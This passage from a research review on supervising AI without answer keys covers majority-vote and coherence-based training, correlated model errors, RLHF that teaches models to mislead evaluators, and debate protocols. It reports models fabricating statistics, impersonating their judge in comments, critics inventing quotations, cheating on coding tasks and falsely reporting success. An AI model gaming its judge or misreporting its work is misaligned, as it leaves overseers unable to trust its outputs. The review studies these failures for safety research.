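| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random errors did not change the direction, but the same number of errors following a shared rule could reverse it. Majority vote matched the correct direction in all five models tested, but it worked less well than correct labels over a whole training run. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model's majority answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions.

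### Searching for labels that fit together

Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a broader kind of agreement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a pretrained model label statements true or false and searches for a set of labels that fit together. The score for a set is

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − I

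The first term measures how confidently the model can predict each label yᵢ for statement xᵢ from the other labeled statements. A hundred labels predicted with 90% confidence add up to −10.5, while a hundred predicted with 50% confidence add up to −69.3. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true. Without it, marking every statement true would score well. The coefficient α sets the balance between the terms.

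Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search builds up a set gradually.

1. The program gives random labels to about eight statements and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement, usually one logically related to those already labelled.
3. The model gives the statement whichever label seems more likely in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
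5. If U has risen, the program keeps the change. If U has fallen by an amount d, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The program can return to a statement and change its label, so it can correct early mistakes. The fifth step allows some changes that make the set of labels worse, because the search could otherwise get stuck on a set that no single change improves. When the search ends, the researchers train the model on the labels it found.

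Models trained this way matched models trained on gold labels at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They beat models trained on human annotators' labels at a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Wen and colleagues first suspected that correct labels had leaked into training, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained none. One of them also reproduced the results with separate code.

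They also tried the method on guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that models do much better than people. It reached 80% accuracy, the same as with gold labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. In a larger test, they used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

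The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to shared error, because labels that marked every popular misconception as true might also be consistent with each other. The 70-billion-parameter model still found the true labels. But TruthfulQA dates from 2021, so the model's pre-training data may have included the questions and their answers.

The method finds whichever concept is most natural to the model, which may not be the one the supervisor wants. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked the model only which poem was better, its answers matched the judge's preferences no more often than random guesses would.

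### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to the pretrained model:

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The set of answers with the highest joint probability can differ from the most likely answer to each question taken separately. In one example, a model gives a 35% chance that someone puts mustard on burgers and a 30% chance that they use mayonnaise. It also gives a 100% chance that anyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers puts it on fries. Mayonnaise on both therefore has a joint probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, so it is the more coherent pair.

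Without its minus sign, χ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model. Favouring coherent answers therefore means favouring answers with a short description. This preference for simplicity is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop models from fitting chance patterns in a small set of labels.

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a supervisor knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the N known ones by at most

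√( (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

With 1,000 known answers and δ at 5%, a set that takes 100 bits to describe could be off by as much as 32 percentage points, and a set that takes 10 bits by as much as 11. The paper also proves that the guarantee on worst-case accuracy improves as the model's probabilities get closer to the process that generates the true answers, and it argues that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to that process.

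The guarantee depends on N, the number of known answers, and a supervisor with no answer key has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone achieves much the same thing, because the pretrained model has already absorbed many correct answers. Their argument for this is informal, not a proof. They also acknowledge that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice, and they have not compared it with other kinds of regularisation.

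The same assumption supports their reply to the objection that a coherent set of answers can be false. They argue that a conspiracy theory may be internally consistent but should score badly because it conflicts with so much of what the model has read. This is convincing for well-documented subjects, but much less so for open research, where the model may have read very little that bears on the answer. By their own account, the guarantee does not hold when the new questions are unrelated to the correct answers the model has learned from.

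The researchers' experiments are small but encouraging. A one-billion-parameter model repeatedly answered school mathematics problems, using its own answers to other problems as examples. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over forty rounds. In preliminary runs, some models settled on a narrow set of bad answers, so the researchers drew half of each new round's samples from the original model.

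In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to applied mathematics problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the misleading solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one by one. But the honest solutions made one another easier to predict than the misleading ones did, and a score based on this predictability favoured the honest solutions. Coherence across related explanations can expose some errors that a weak judge misses, although a model trained to deceive might also learn to keep its explanations coherent.

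### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Training on agreement can also entrench a mistake. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. A majority vote over nine samples will then choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. If training on that wrong answer raises its share to 70%, the next vote will choose it 90% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

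Errors can also spread from one question to another. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and tested it on separate competition problems. With two of three training sets, its best scores matched those from training on correct labels. With the third, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which the researchers point out earns the highest possible reward.

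*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports similar failures. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

The collapse may not be visible in the explanations. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also reasoned correctly through a problem about a spinning wheel and again answered 0, earning full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that reasoning stays largely intact after this kind of collapse. A supervisor would miss the problem by reading only the reasoning, which looks sound, or by comparing only the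 final answers, which agree perfectly. Checking whether each answer follows from its own reasoning would reveal it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on agreement with rewards based on a model's own confidence. Every method improved accuracy at first and reduced it later. How soon accuracy fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, and less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of questions avoided the later drop, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

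These failures are compatible with the results from Wilson and colleagues, whose training runs lasted only 20 steps. At that stage, a model's wrong answers are specific to each question and mostly cancel out. They stop canceling once the model starts to give the same answer to everything, because the error is then shared across questions. Even within 20 steps, the gap between the average majority-vote reward and the lower accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15.

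The remedies that work best bring in outside information. According to *Checking the Checkers*, requiring a proof of the majority answer in the proof checker Lean worked about as well as correct labels. One model averaged 35.40 across nine tests with the proofs and 35.56 with the labels. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that use no outside information can delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that some errors in majority labels generally can't be found without outside supervision.

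### Features that stand out more than truth

Most tests of unsupervised elicitation use datasets with about as many true statements as false ones. Every statement in these datasets is definitely true or false, and truth is the most obvious difference between them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes each of these conditions in turn.

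Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods tested, looks for truth in a model's internal activity. The researcher gives the model two copies of a question about whether a claim is true, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A simple classifier, called a probe, is trained on the model's activity to give the two copies confident and opposite scores. A probe that detects truth would do this, but so would one that detects anything else that reverses between the copies, such as whether the answer agrees with a person mentioned in the question.

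Canavan and colleagues also tested a probe trained only on easy comparisons of numbers, and bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels statements using its own earlier labels as examples. They chose bootstrapped prompting as a substitute for internal coherence maximisation because it needs less compute and earlier work had found its labels similarly accurate. They did not test internal coherence maximisation itself or any method that retrains the model.

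In the researchers' first test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. They picked one solution at random and added a distracting feature. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the question mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, less than five when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense.

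The results for political statements were more worrying. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When Canavan and colleagues asked which statements were accurate, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. A supervisor who could not check the facts would have seen a confident and internally consistent set of labels.

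The second test was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones. The training data was unbalanced, with at least 99% of it safe. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen malicious sequence above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50%. No method trained on this data scored above 75%. The probe that was instead trained on number comparisons scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an eight-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, however, some probes trained only on wrong solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set.

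The third test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but all of them were about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics. This is a serious problem for supervising conceptual research, where a useful method has to identify questions that have no clear answer.

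Canavan and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the results. They combined up to 256 probes, hoping to detect truth even if it was not the most prominent feature, and weighted each probe by its agreement with the rest or by its accuracy on the number comparisons. They also trained a single probe on both the contrast-consistency goal and the number comparisons. Both methods helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably. Combining probes built from the main differences between the "yes" and "no" copies was the only approach that didn't favour political leaning over factual accuracy.

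### Different models with the same mistakes

Comparing several models can expose the quirks of one, but not the errors they share. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that language models' wrong answers are systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this for 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer. If questions had three wrong options and models chose among them at random, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between them.

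More accurate models shared more of their errors, which is a problem for supervising the best models with a panel of other good ones. Part of this overlap may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake, and this will happen most often with strong models. Some wrong options are also much more tempting than others, which could lead models to the same mistake. Even so, agreement between two accurate models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

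Bowkis and colleagues extend this concern from votes to research. They imagine AI agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next generation of agents is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But if they all assume the same wrong theory of how such agents behave, they could all be misleading.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose the chance that the agents are scheming is 50% before we see any papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if they are not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case they provide no evidence either way. If the results do not change that 10%, the chance of scheming is about 5%, some fifty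 times higher.

The overall conclusion can therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI research than for human research, because copies of a model share their parameters, training data and anything they learned to overlook in training. Human reviewers also share biases. A shared assumption is also harder to find in a larger body of research. Combining only a few key papers would be simpler, but the supervisor would then depend on whoever selected them.

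Comparing models two at a time may miss some of the dependence between them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two results are independent coin flips, and a third is positive when the first two differ and negative when they match. Any two of these results look unrelated, but the three together contain only two results' worth of information.

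### Evidence that would settle the question

More agreement of the same kind would not settle whether judges share their errors. Similarly, Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data alone could not show which of their weak supervisors would mislead a student. Researchers need questions on which a consensus existed and the truth later came out. Findings published after a model's training data ends would work, as long as some overturned the consensus and others confirmed it. If all of them overturned it, a method could score well just by contradicting the majority.

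Researchers could record the models' answers to such questions, train the models on majority votes or coherent labels, and see which answers change. If agreement contains information about truth, more answers should change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If training only reinforces existing beliefs, the models should hold the overturned beliefs more firmly, as well as the confirmed ones. About 100 changed answers on independent questions would distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence.

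Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well agents combine evidence, using sets of correlated events with known outcomes. An agent would have to judge how likely each claim is to be true and how likely several claims are to be wrong together. An agent that treated ten papers sharing the same assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence would do badly on this test.

Neither experiment is possible for questions whose answers never become known, such as many in ethics. For these questions, a supervisor could try to make the judges' errors less alike, for example by using models with different training data and giving them different evidence. Agreement would then be more informative, but the supervisor would still have to estimate from other subjects how many errors the judges share.

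## Can judges tell a sound explanation from a persuasive one?

Judges who usually make independent errors can still all be wrong if the same fluent explanation convinces each of them. Rubrics, expert ratings and weaker supervisors work only if judges respond more to soundness than to fluency. This condition is hardest to maintain during training, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge can increase its reward either by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

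### Training for approval

Most chatbots learn partly from human feedback. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's responses, train a second model to predict them, and train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

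Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
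| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. After the model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, its explanations led evaluators to choose the wrong answer more than half the time.

After training, the reading model gave more convincing made-up statistics for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. People struggled to follow the programming model's tangled code, so they relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed.

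The study's design explains some of this. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, so it gained nothing from passing the others. Three minutes was also too short for judges to read a passage of several thousand words. Models trained on correct answers misled people far less often, so the cause was the flawed reward rather than training in general.

Stronger models exploit model judges in similar ways. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the verdict of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The trained model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training,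 and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Selecting the answers a judge prefers can have the same effect as training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each question and kept the ones a weaker judge rated highest. On a set of ten coding questions, choosing from more solutions made the selected solution more convincing but less often correct. But on visual logic puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Seeking a judge's approval does harm only when it is easier to exploit the judge's mistakes than to solve the problem.

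### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 90 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 82 of the 100. If training removes each kind of error as often as reviewers catch it, nine of each remain after one round, and reviewers catch half of them. After a second round, about one obvious error and eight subtle ones remain, and reviewers catch only 18%.

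The model has improved, and about 7 errors now get past review instead of 18. But a supervisor who remembers catching four errors in five will trust a clean review too much. The results from Wen and colleagues were worse than this example, because the total number of errors hardly fell. Training had mostly made the errors harder to recognise.

Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's errors may not look like human ones, so reviewers may not think to check for them. For example, an AI agent might build a test of whether another model is scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, though it is easy to fix once someone notices it. People may be unable to find other errors if the argument depends on concepts they cannot follow.

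Current models still make many obvious errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most such behaviour today, but the worry is about the errors that remain after developers have trained away the obvious ones.

### Explanations that argue for one side

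An explanation can help a reader notice that an answer is wrong, or it can persuade the reader to accept the wrong answer. Researchers test this with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from the adviser. When the adviser argued against their existing beliefs, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

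Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that an adviser's arguments had no clear effect on how accurately people judged claims about science and technology. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers had the adviser argue for the false claim as often as for the true one, so the trial measures how well people resist deliberate advocacy. People may respond differently to a model that usually argues for what it takes to be true.

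*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this problem by letting the model choose its own answer, although the judges were also models. On logic puzzles, a one-sided defence helped the judges recognise correct solutions but also made them accept more wrong ones. Explanations that make people or models more likely to agree will look helpful when the adviser is usually right, and do the most damage on questions where it is often wrong.

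Model judges tend to accept too much, even when no advocate is arguing for an answer. *SLMJury* (2026) found that accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60 to 65% of the mistakes made by its three best small judges. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early model judge that believed a lone advocate about 90% of the time. This tendency is worse on harder problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used models to detect solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, and the models tended to miss the shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves.

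Length and emphasis sway model judges as well. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. Under a 150-word limit, it used bold type and emphatic language instead. Showing the judge two solutions side by side did not help, because the judge preferred one for reasons unrelated to correctness.

### How debate is meant to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help judges who would otherwise hear only one side. In a typical version, one model answers a question and a second model of equal ability argues against the answer. They take turns replying, a less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make arguing for the right answer the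 best way to win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program, too long for a person to review in full. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent then disputes a single step, which calls a library of existing code, and the author cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

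If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, an opponent who can always tell which half contains the error can narrow the dispute to that step in twenty halvings. But this works only if the opponent can find the error and the judge recognises it when shown.

### Debates with human judges

Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges picked which of two statements they thought was true, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges lacked expertise rather than access to the evidence, because nobody hid a source text from them.

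The gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Judging from the percentages, about 90 people read the debates and about 80 heard from a single adviser. With groups that small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably above guessing or above the adviser group's 48.8%. The debate group also started well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Confidence was still useful as a warning. Across this group and a similar one that went on to discuss the debates, people who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time.

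Combining the judges' verdicts raised accuracy further. In a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from the debates.

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 64.2% to 71.1%, whereas a lone adviser lowered it. Debate left a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two groups.

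Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. Their 369 participants read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to make them longer or to add jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to facts presented early on. These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants could say which side the researchers had altered, and those who could were less likely to believe that side.

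The researchers kept only alterations that had already changed at least one model judge's verdict, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to persuade people, and such training might produce stronger tricks.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because the study used only four stories and kept the same order throughout each one. Judges may have found the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first easier to solve.

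In several earlier trials, debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for instance, the judge learned about a short story only through the debaters' quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in such trials shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters giving the judge missing evidence, which would not much help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot understand it.

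### Debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues had model judges read debates on the same subjects.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could not help them much and could distract them.

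Discussion between model judges sometimes made their judgments worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, although with three judges that reversal could be due to chance.

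Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a judge that could see everything but was less capable than the model it judged. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Compared with one-sided advice, debate raised the score for the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

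Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In one pairing where debate failed, the judge working without a critic had verified solutions in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers examined. With a critic, that fell to between 16 and 31%, because the judge summarised the critic's claims instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers who have some questions with known answers can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

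Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. If this holds more widely, a single independent critique may replace a full debate with less effort when the goal is one verdict.

### Training debaters and critics

A judge that gives better verdicts on a fixed set of answers may not train a better model, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's remaining weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues tested this by repeating their mathematics training with a critic. The same model learned to act as both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Neither role had access to the correct answers during training.

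Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with training on the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with training on correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. More usefully, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak, so a developer without correct answers to check against would not have to know when to stop training.

The critics behaved less honestly than these results might suggest. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, they learned to attack almost everything and quibble about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, they invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. A rebuttal from the solver then helped keep accuracy up, which it had not done with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate works, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless something like a word limit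 restrains them.

The group also trained critics on problems with known answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do it well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against the solver, improved only slowly. This suggests that weak judges can be hard to convince of the truth, even for a critic rewarded for doing so.

Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy on its coding questions, but selecting the most effective critiques produced no measurable further gain. The test had 28 questions across three subjects, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

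### Flaws that nobody can find

The obfuscated-argument problem arises when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

A lie can be easier to defend than to expose. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime. It divides the range that would have to contain the smaller factor into four parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these four claims is false but can't tell which. If it disputes a true claim, it loses. If it picks the false one, the dishonest debater divides that part into four again, and the honest debater has to make another guess.

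Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which divides the work differently. The prover breaks its argument into claims, as before. The estimator only has to give a probability for each claim, not find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the prover gains or loses in proportion to the error.

In the example, the estimator can estimate that exactly one of the four claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 75% probability of being true but gives the number no chance of being prime. If the prover picks a claim and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.25 if the claim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Since three of the four claims are true, its average gain is zero. The prover also earns a reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its main answer, but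 here the estimator does not, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

The authors prove that an honest prover can win with a suitable argument, and that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can stop a dishonest one from profiting. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which they corrected in July 2026. The guarantee that honest provers win has two main conditions. One is that the prover can correctly answer every question its argument might be broken into. The other is stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most

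ρε

where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and all of them must hold, ρ is 10. An honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the debate breaks the argument down. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. Noise in training could easily hide a reward that small.

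The protocol therefore suits conclusions with many separate pieces of support better than long chains of reasoning, which are common in philosophy. It will reject a correct but fragile argument if the prover can't find a sturdier one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are fragile. The estimator's computation also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each stage, which is a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

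The proof also assumes that people judge the final, smallest claims correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will hold for research. A debate about whether a model is safe might depend on how relevant one experiment is, and experts could disagree about that too. Debate would still help if each small question were easier to judge than the original one, but nobody knows how often that is the case.

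The first attempt to train models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained debaters on reading questions, but the debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped producing informative arguments. They attribute this to a gap between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training. But their debaters had only one billion parameters and had to argue about passages of several thousand words, so the experiment is weak evidence about capable models.

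### What a decisive test would need

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters but tested them on mathematics with a model judge. Carro's and Liu's teams used human judges, but their debaters were only told to argue well, not trained to win. We would learn much more from an experiment that combined trained debaters with human judges. It could use recently finished research projects as stand-ins for tasks where nobody knows the answer. Non-experts could judge explanations from three versions of a model: one before training, one trained for a judge's approval and one trained through debate.

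The most important measure would be the share of wrong explanations that people accept, reported separately from the share of right ones they reject. If debate makes judges respond to soundness, training with debate should not lead them to accept more wrong explanations, even as the explanations become more polished. Approval training should serve as a check that the questions are hard enough to mislead people. The groups would also have to be larger than in studies so far, because detecting a ten-point difference between two groups takes roughly 400 independent judgements in each.

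Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors get past review, but planted errors may differ from those that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly recognised bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on errors that arose unintentionally from training on human approval. A convincing test of judges would therefore need to include errors that nobody planted.

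## Can an argument be checked when its conclusion is unknown?

A judge is hardest to mislead when they can check each step of an argument without trusting its author. This matters most in open research, where the explanation is usually the main result. Mathematicians have little use for a bare "yes" to a conjecture. They want the proof, which is also how they find out whether the "yes" is right. Fields differ greatly in how much of an argument anyone can check this way. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but there is no comparable procedure for arguments in ethics.

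### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results, so fluent writing has no effect on the outcome. The check works even when nobody knows beforehand whether the statement is true, because a proof that passes establishes its conclusion.

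A large test of this kind of checking came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems attempted. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A model can therefore produce proofs much faster than specialists can read them.

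The manuscripts without formal proofs needed ordinary checking, and some failed it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after releasing them. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

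About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. Both figures come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before trusting a formal proof written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the question that people wanted answered?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one?
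4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can deal with the last three. The first needs someone who understands the mathematics.

### Matching the statement to the question

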